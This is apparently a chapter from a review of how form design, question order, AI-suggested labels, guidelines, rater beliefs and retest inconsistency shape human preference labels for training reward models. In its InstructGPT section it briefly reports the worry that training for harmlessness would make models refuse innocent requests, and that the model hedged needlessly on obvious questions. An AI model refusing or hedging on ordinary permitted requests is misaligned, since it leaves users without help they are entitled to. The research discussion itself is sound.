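| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

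Workers who used version D labeled a quarter more tweets as hate speech than those who used version A. Workers also tended to say yes to a question more often when it came first. This happened for hate speech in both pairs of versions that reversed the question order (B and C, D and E), but for offensive language only in D and E.

Some of these order effects are better supported than others. Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels between B and C. That is hard to reconcile with the published percentages, which give a t-value of only about 2 if all 9,000 or so labels per version are treated as independent. The true value should be even lower, because labels from the same worker aren't independent. The same calculation gives about 6 for the 4.6-point difference in offensive language labels between D and E, so that effect is much less likely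 to be due to chance.

In a 2022 experiment by members of the same group, which Kern and colleagues summarize, annotators also labeled more tweets as hate speech when that question came first (46.6%, against 39.3% when it came second). But the single screen produced more offensive language labels than either split version in 2022, and the fewest in 2023. Developers therefore can't assume that putting questions on one screen will always push answers in the same direction.

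Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. They tested the models on 750 other tweets, with labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the positive and negative labels, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language.

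The models' predictions give better evidence that the single screen shifted answers systematically. For offensive language, predictions from the four models trained on split-screen labels agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90). The single-screen model agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75, whereas random noise should have affected all five models about equally. For hate speech, no version stood out, and agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

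However, the models didn't do better on test labels from the version they were trained on, whereas Bansal and colleagues' reward models did better in their own format. The source of the test labels mattered more. Models scored lower on offensive language, and higher on hate speech, when the test labels came from the single screen. Changing the form between two tests could therefore raise or lower the same model's score.

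Kern and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell which are right. Workers who saw both options at once may have ticked one and moved on, or thought too hard about the difference between hateful and merely offensive. The second idea is related to Hsee's work on joint evaluation. Workers who went through all their tweets twice may have been tired or bored the second time. Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth version with the single screen's options in reverse order.

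### Scores first, choice second

HelpSteer2's raters had to fill in ten scores, five per response, before choosing between the two responses. Wang and colleagues always used this order, so their data can't show whether scoring first changed the choice.

Research on surveys and customer reviews suggests that scoring responses first might change which one raters choose. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) cites findings that answering specific questions first strengthens their correlation with the overall rating, and that scoring the parts of an experience first changes the overall score. Suppose that 20% of raters who choose first would pick the response they later score lower. If scoring first led half of them to change their choice to match their scores, only 10% would show a conflict. This could partly explain the close match between scores and choices in HelpSteer2.

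That isn't necessarily a flaw, because a rater who has just checked both responses for mistakes may choose more carefully than one who picks the friendlier response at a glance. But the choice then adds less to what the scores already show. Asking half the raters to choose first would reveal how much the order matters.

The only test of this route on chatbot preferences addressed a different question, whether raters notice when the form misreports their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked the rater to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

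In 91% of the 200 cases, participants didn't point out the switch. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The switch was hard to spot because the page had no A or B label and didn't show the second response. Some people may have noticed and said nothing, and some justifications fit the original choice better than the substitute. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so we can't tell whether the switch changed their preferences. Still, the experiment shows that a written justification, which HelpSteer2 also collected, is weak evidence that the form recorded the rater's intended choice.

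### The previous item in the queue

Raters usually judge many items in a row. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied three crowdsourced datasets and found that workers' answers were correlated with their answers to the previous item. The correlation could be positive or negative, so a poor item could lower or raise the next score. A rater quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), who was scoring how subjective texts were, noticed that they tended to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. The Estonian paper lists similar reports from other tasks, including a 2024 study of hate speech labels by Beck (one of Kern's co-authors) and others.

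This kind of shift should affect ratings more than choices. Suppose an excellent answer makes a rater harsher about the next item. In a pairwise comparison, both responses follow the same item, so the shift cancels, as a rater's general generosity does. When raters score responses one at a time, A may follow an excellent answer and B a poor one, so the shift doesn't cancel. With a shuffled queue, this only adds noise, but if the old model's responses always come before the new model's, it systematically biases the comparison between them.

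Arena's votes can be used to test whether one chatbot comparison affects the next. Users can vote for either response, a tie or "both are bad". The site picks which models appear, so users don't control how strong the previous pair was. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes on models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. They found that seeing a stronger model didn't make users more likely to reject both responses in the next pair.

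Users did become harsher over the following months, though. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual users became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues still found the rise after controlling for prompt type and changes to the site, and they think people had come to expect more as AI improved.

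Choices between the two responses were much more stable than ratings. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share stayed the same from month to month in 2024. A rating of 3 from January may not mean the same as a 3 from June, but a preference for A over B probably means the same in both months.

The finding about the previous pair may not apply to paid raters. Arena's users write their own prompts and can stop at any time, while a paid rater may judge dozens of pairs in one sitting. The test also covered only "both are bad" votes, so it doesn't show whether the previous pair affects which response people choose.

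### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far suggestions can move subjective judgements. Crowd workers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw either a list of GPT-4's tags, with or without a note that the tags came from an AI, or a form with GPT-4's tags already highlighted. Five workers tagged each quote under each condition.

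Without suggestions, at least three of the five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 40% of its tags. Suggestions raised this to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them, but didn't save time. All five workers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's tags when the tags were hidden and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. One tag, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, rose from 4 quotes to 19.

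GPT-4 also scored much higher against these labels. Its F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's. A developer who tests an AI judge on human labels would likewise inflate the judge's score by letting the raters see its answers first.

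Some of the change could be an improvement, because suggestions can remind people of things they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, gives the example of someone complaining that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. The annotators overlooked the clue that the speaker might be vegetarian, but the AI caught it. Schroeder and colleagues' task had no correct answers, so they couldn't separate useful reminders from undue influence.

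Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could separate them in *Human-AI Complementarity* because their raters checked whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. Nine groups of raters got different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, and a tenth group worked alone. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and right only about 60% of the time.

| Rater accuracy | No help | Evidence only | Evidence, reasoning and verdict |
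|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
| When the AI was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% | significantly below 61.5% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning followed the AI too readily when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence got some of the benefit without that overreliance. The verdict without reasoning or a confidence score had no statistically significant effect when the AI was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate overall.

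The form also affects how easily people accept a wrong suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and put errors in some of them. People who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. By the same logic, a preference form that asks for a justification only when a rater disagrees with the suggested choice would encourage agreement.

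People with a more favorable view of AI missed more of the errors. But people handled the last seven suggestions the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't measure how much suggestions changed people's answers.

None of these experiments showed raters a suggestion about which of two chatbot responses was better. Preferences between responses are often more like Schroeder and colleagues' subjective tags than a figure in a table, so suggestions could have a large effect on them too. HelpSteer3's rule against using language models guards against this only if raters follow it, since a rater who secretly asks a chatbot which response is better has seen a suggested answer. Researchers who want an AI's opinion can reveal its labels only after the annotators have recorded their own, as *WhoSaidIt* did.

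## Instructions to raters and rules about what comes first

Raters' answers also depend on what the developer asks them to look for. Most guidelines list several qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Some include a priority rule for deciding which quality matters more when two conflict. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters one priority rule for training and the opposite one for testing.

Ouyang and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to consider whether each response was helpful, truthful and harmless. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

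The team did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much a model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and the team worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests too. They left the problem for later work.

The reward model therefore learned to predict judgements made under one rule, while OpenAI evaluated the result under the other. Evaluation raters still preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This suggests that the more helpful response was usually also the more truthful one.

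Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. One would expect this after training on labels that put helpfulness first, but OpenAI didn't train a second model on the same pairs labeled under the opposite rule, so it's hard to know how much the rule contributed.

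The team also asked contractors to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about uncertainty, and the trained model then hedged on questions with fairly obvious answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging because of the instruction, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

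### What four sets of guidelines ask for

InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines have the most detailed priority rule of the four. Truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness for most tasks. But raters should prefer a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes area such as therapy, loan applications or medical advice. If two responses are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters should choose the one less likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they can't tell.

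Anthropic left much more to its raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers largely used their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. It told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

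Anthropic's raters also judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations, so they didn't have to decide between them. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful response, and in others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the balance between the two qualities depended on how Anthropic mixed the data. Anthropic later advised other developers to have raters mostly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction, because it believed its own approach had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

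The meaning of "harmful" may also have changed during the project. In a later message to selected workers, Anthropic suggested treating factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. Workers who didn't get that message may have kept judging harm without considering accuracy.

For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each response was helpful, natural in its language, and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically. The list of questions had no order of priority and ended with an instruction to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference".

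Dubois and colleagues hired people whose preferences resembled their own. They gave applicants 25 comparisons on which most of the five student authors had agreed, and kept the 16 who matched them best. They later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. The guidelines had no rule about length or lists, and the workers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with lists 69%.

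For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues ranked five qualities in this order: overall helpfulness, correctness, clarity, length, and complexity of language. The last two are normally used only to break ties. This resembles the rule OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data, except that the helpfulness score is meant to sum up all the other qualities, including correctness. A factual error therefore counts at the first step, and each rater decides how much.

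Some of the HelpSteer3 rules are very specific. In one example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Raters should prefer a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong over one that names England but gets the date and city right, because the user asked for the winner. Another rule covers responses in the wrong language. If the prompt is in Chinese, raters should take two points off the clarity score for a response in English and four for one in Japanese, because they can assume the user is fluent in English. A user who doesn't read English would presumably want the same deduction for both.

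Harmlessness is not among HelpSteer3's five qualities. Raters skip any task that requests unsafe content or asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, even if the request is part of a story. InstructGPT's evaluators had a special rule for high-stakes topics, but HelpSteer3 should contain almost no judgements about them, so a developer who trains only on HelpSteer3 learns little about how people weigh usefulness against risk.

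### One pair under several rules

Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan for Lisbon. Response A is a full itinerary with several wrong opening times, and it scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for truthfulness. Response B is plainer but entirely correct, and it scores 4 and 5. The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness first, as in InstructGPT's training data | A |
| Truthfulness first | B |
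| Truthfulness first, with the exception in InstructGPT's evaluation | B, because A is only one point more helpful |
| The rater's own judgement, as in AlpacaFarm | Depends on the rater |
| Overall helpfulness first, as in HelpSteer3 | Depends on how much the errors lower A's overall score |

Another approach is to add the scores, with a weight of $w$ for helpfulness and $1-w$ for truthfulness. A then gets $5w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 2w$, and B gets $4w + 5(1-w) = 5 - w$. A wins when

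$$3 + 2w > 5 - w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So the winner changes when helpfulness carries two thirds of the weight. A strict priority rule is the same sum with an extreme weight. On scales from 1 to 5, "helpfulness first" means that one point of helpfulness outweighs a four-point difference in truthfulness, which requires a $w$ above 0.8. "Truthfulness first" requires a $w$ below 0.2.

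No single weight can reproduce InstructGPT's evaluation rule. In a second pair, C scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for truthfulness, while D scores 2 and 5. If three points count as "much more helpful" and one point as "slightly less truthful", C wins on an ordinary topic, which requires a $w$ above 0.25, but D wins on a medical question, which requires a $w$ below 0.25. A reward model trained on such labels would have to learn that truthfulness matters more on some topics than on others.

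If the developer doesn't set a rule, raters apply their own weights. If those weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, about 44% of raters choose A and 56% choose B, and a Bradley-Terry model learns that B is ahead by about 0.22. The model would learn the same small gap if all the raters found the pair nearly tied, but here most of them clearly preferred one.

Mixing rules has a similar effect. If half the labels come from raters who put helpfulness first and half from raters who put truthfulness first, A and B each win half the time and get equal scores. This can happen by accident when a developer revises the guidelines during a project, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and then trains on all the labels together.

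A rule that ranks one quality above another matters only when the two conflict. If they conflict in 10% of pairs, reversing the rule changes at most 10% of the labels, which a developer could easily miss in the overall agreement figures. But all of those changes favor the same quality, so the shift is systematic.

### The same items under different instructions

Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect labels and the models trained on them. The clearest experiment comes from hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

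| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Changing the question from "do you personally feel" to "does this post meet the criteria" made almost no difference by itself. People who got only a short definition agreed about as little as those who gave their own view, and similar posts divided both groups. Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement.

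The guidelines don't seem to have made people much stricter or more lenient overall. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement as $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the overall share of one label, so the published figures imply that the less common label made up about 20% of answers in the first group and 17% in the second. If it was the same label in both groups, the guidelines mainly got people to apply it to the same posts. But labels on individual posts may have changed even though the totals were similar, and the agreement figures don't show how often the majority verdict on a post changed.

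Studies closer to chatbot preferences are harder to interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on building large preference datasets, tested several labeling procedures on pairs that people had already labeled. People working without AI tools matched the original labels on 81% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 76% of more subjective ones. An AI model given human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. The procedure clearly mattered for the AI model, but people would probably have disagreed with some of the original labels even if they had repeated the original procedure.

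*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared instructions to score outputs against a rubric with instructions to choose the preferred output. People tended to prefer the higher-quality outputs, but these were often longer too. The researchers then regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which one was longer, and returning raters judged 300 matched comparisons. On the researchers' assumptions, about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance was associated with length. For example, if raters had originally picked the better output 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would be linked to length. A rule like HelpSteer3's, in which length decides only ties, is meant to prevent this, but testing whether it works would require showing raters the same pairs with and without the rule.

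HelpSteer3 provides weak evidence that raters respond to specific instructions. Wang and colleagues asked the raters of programming answers to check whether the code had enough comments. These raters mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their written justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues think the instruction is the likely reason, but the programming answers were also longer and were judged by different raters.

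*LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, has a better design for isolating such effects. Raters judged the same pairs of answers on the same screen, with and without a label, and with the answers in random order. The researchers repeatedly split the data for each condition in half, and the two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences (reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it), so a sizeable difference between the conditions would be hard to attribute to chance.

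The phrasing of instructions can also affect AI judges. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gave a language model several versions of one prompt that were meant to be equivalent. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while swapping in synonyms had no statistically significant effect. Developers who reuse human guidelines as a prompt for an AI judge should therefore test several phrasings.

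### What raters believe about the model

Guidelines can also affect preferences by changing what raters believe the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it sometimes swerves. Two raters who want the same things from the car can watch the same clip of it on the cliff road and disagree about whether to encourage that choice, because they have different beliefs about how well it drives.

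To test this, they randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, shown side by side in random order. All the clips showed legal driving over the same route for the same length of time, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

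After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analyzed 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small by the paper's classification (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a random person who had seen the crash would lean further towards caution than a random person from the other group about 66% of the time.

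Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show which video changed people's preferences. The researchers used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, which they defend as a way to remove careless answers. But if the crash video made people less sure about some pairs, the group averages would be based on different pairs.

In a separate simulation, agents learned from simulated raters' preferences to cross a grid with a cliff. An agent that moved without errors earned an average return of 7.92 if the raters knew this, and at most 3.49 if they expected errors. But an agent that made random moves 10% of the time did better with raters who thought it made no errors (3.11) than with raters who knew its error rate (1.47).

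Nobody seems to have run the experiment on chatbot answers. Suppose a user asks for a tax deadline, and one response gives a date while the other gives the same date and suggests checking the official website. Raters may find the suggestion unnecessary if they trust the model, but want it if they have seen it invent dates. Wang and colleagues set some of these beliefs for HelpSteer3's raters, telling them to assume that the assistant can't use the internet, open files or know today's date, and to skip tasks that require any of these.

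Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters examples of what the current model does before they start. They warn that the examples have to be representative, because a developer could also steer preferences by hiding the model's failures.

### When the request itself is unclear

Raters can follow the same guidelines and still disagree because the user's request has more than one reasonable meaning. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues used the gap between a rater's two helpfulness scores as that rater's preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

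The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out the rarest causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
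| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

About a fifth of the disagreements involved an unclear task, or roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. These figures are rough because the researchers read only 50 to 100 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). With samples that small, a share of 20% could be off by around ten points.

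One of the unclear requests was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed the program's command prompt and waited for input. Ranking helpfulness above truthfulness, or the reverse, doesn't settle which response is better, because each is helpful on its own reading of the request. Raters need a rule for unclear requests. HelpSteer3's rule generally favors the response that addresses the ambiguity, but neither response here seems to do so.

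Length was the most common cause, and it should be easier to settle with a rule. Zhang and colleagues used the helpfulness scores given to each response separately, so the 44% doesn't test HelpSteer2's rule about tied responses, which applied only when raters compared the two responses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect differences in individual taste, not mistakes by raters, so developers shouldn't treat them as random noise. Their reward models barely reflected these differences. A model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when raters had agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 0.86 when most had called a tie.

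But an apparent difference in taste can also come from a gap in the guidelines. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people disagreed about hate speech until they received detailed criteria, and then they mostly agreed. They were now judging whether a post met the criteria instead of giving their own opinions, which had probably not changed.

### One reading or the rater's own view

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which ask all raters to apply the same view, from descriptive guidelines, which invite raters' own views. They don't think either is better in general, but they argue that a developer should choose one deliberately, because otherwise the data will neither capture the range of opinion nor reflect a single standard.

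The main argument for prescriptive guidelines is that developers often need a model to behave in one particular way. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse certain requests needs labels that reflect its policy, whatever individual raters think of it. Disagreement between raters also helps with quality control, because it means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. If the developer publishes the guidelines, outsiders can see which view the data reflect and object to it.

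Prescriptive guidelines are hard to write. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021. Even long guidelines don't cover every case, so raters still have to use their own judgement, and two raters may each apply the same word consistently but in different ways. Someone also has to decide whose views to write down, and the views of people who weren't consulted may be left out.

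High agreement under such guidelines is also weak evidence of what users want. HelpSteer3's raters could all take two points off an English answer to a Chinese question without checking whether Chinese speakers would mind.

Descriptive guidelines are better for learning what people think and which questions divide them. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, a pattern that a single fixed standard could hide. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used descriptive guidelines to study chatbots that remember their users. The researchers asked people which answer they would rather receive, without suggesting that a more personalized answer was better. If they had told people to reward personalization, they couldn't have found out whether people liked it.

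The drawback of collecting differing opinions is that a developer needs many more raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. One toxicity study they cite had 641 raters but only 15 items, whereas HelpSteer3 has three to five raters per pair. Real differences of opinion are also difficult to tell from careless answers, and combining the answers into one majority label discards the disagreement the developer set out to collect.

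An ordinary reward model fits prescriptive data better because it gives each response a single score. Zhang and colleagues built models that predict a range of scores for each response, so they can tell a response that divides people from one that everyone finds average. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. They improved AUROC by 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

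AlpacaFarm falls between the two approaches, because Dubois and colleagues invited workers to use their own preferences but hired those who agreed with the researchers. The resulting labels represent the range of public opinion poorly, and they don't follow a written standard that anyone could check.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having raters record which guideline they relied on for each item, so that prescriptive data is easier to check. Most projects don't record this information. If InstructGPT's raters had noted when helpfulness decided a comparison, OpenAI could have found the labels most likely to change under the opposite rule and asked raters to judge only those pairs again.

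## How often raters change their own answers

Raters change some of their answers when they judge the same pairs again, even if the guidelines and the form stay the same. Developers need to know how often this happens so they don't mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the format. Suppose raters pick a different winner on 20% of pairs after a developer rewrites the instructions. If they would have changed 18% of their answers anyway, the new instructions account for very little of the change.

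Few preference datasets can provide a baseline for how often raters change their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used datasets.

### Seventy-five comparisons, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct measurement on chatbot answers. In its retest, ten people preferred the same response again in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT in their own lives. A model answered each question twice, once with notes about the person's habits and recent activities and once without, and the researchers favored pairs that differed substantially. Paid raters comparing similar answers to a stranger's questions would probably be less consistent. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier choices, which would raise the rate of agreement.

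The results depended on how strongly people had preferred a response the first time:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the 75 comparisons were independent, the standard error of the 68% would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{75}} \approx 0.054$$

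which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten people supplied all the answers and some people are probably steadier than others. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the interval would widen to about 54% to 82%.

Strong and slight preferences differ in stability by about 15 points, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time if both were equally stable. The researchers relied on this gap when they decided to train and test their reward model only on strong preferences. They may still be right that strong preferences are more stable, since larger studies of moral choices have found that people change their answers more often on hard comparisons.

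The 32% flip rate may also include switches to "about the same". All 75 first answers named a winner, although 18% of the judgements in the main dataset were ties, so the researchers presumably repeated only pairs that had a winner. If 18% of the second answers were ties, about 13 of the 24 changes would be switches to a tie and 11 would be reversals. People would then have reversed their choice in about 18% of the pairs where they picked a winner both times, compared with 32% if nobody chose a tie.

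Asking raters the same question again may produce at least as many reversals as the 17% to 23% seen when Dsouza and Kovatchev's students switched formats.

### Accidental repeats in older data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had happened to score similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a slider, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers found similar items with software that compares the meanings of texts, and called a person's two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

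| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, a person may have given the two responses different scores because one was better, so neither the 20% nor the 36% measures how often raters change their own answers.

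The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median person was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. That could happen if a few people had many consistent pairs, or if the median excluded people with no inconsistent pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to the 44 in which the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

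These cases show that large changes happen, but not how often. The researchers selected all 44 from pairs whose scores already differed by at least 15 points, and they acknowledge that this rules out estimating a base rate. To calculate one, we would need to know how many of the 547 consistent pairs also had identical text. The share of identical repeats that changed by at least 15 points could be anywhere from 7% (44 of 591), if all 547 did, to 100%, if none did.

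Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. According to Kirk and colleagues, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model at every turn after the first, so the same text could appear twice at once. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as the reply to someone who thanked the model for its advice. A participant is unlikely to type the same message in a later session and get exactly the same reply. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which a slider would record if it started in the middle and the participant never moved it.

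PluriHarms can test whether rewording a prompt changes people's scores, because people scored different prompts that asked for similar things. The data cover 100 people and seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt is about children tormenting a stray cat, and the more harmful one is about children systematically abusing a stray cat for days. People should score such prompts differently, so these four pairs shouldn't count towards a flip rate.

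The other three pairs made the same request in different words. Among the 281 times someone scored both versions, the results were:

| Gap between the two scores | Share |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

People's scores moved by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with minor wording changes, and about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores.

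These figures combine the effect of rewording with ordinary inconsistency, because nobody scored an identical prompt twice. If people would have moved by more than 15 points on 25% of exact repeats, the new wording would explain only a small part of the 29%. The published breakdown of the other four pairs, combined with the reworded pairs, implies that at least 368 of the 673 gaps were larger than 15 points, which contradicts the headline figure of 240.

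Raters can also change a score without changing their preference. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, the median slider gap was 34 points when readers named a winner, so moving one score by 15 points would leave most winners unchanged.

### Retests of moral choices

The largest retests concern moral choices rather than chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and their details each time so that people would not recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 of the 1,410 participants. These 404 completed three to five sessions within two weeks and passed the attention checks, so they were probably more careful than most.

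On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. A flip rate for the same answers would be higher. If someone picks patient A in a share $s$ of the repeats, two of their answers chosen at random differ with probability

$$2s(1-s)$$

This is 32% for $s = 0.8$ and 11% for $s = 0.94$. The conversion is rough because it assumes everyone is equally consistent, but it suggests that people changed their choices on the hardest kidney comparisons about as often as on the chatbot answers.

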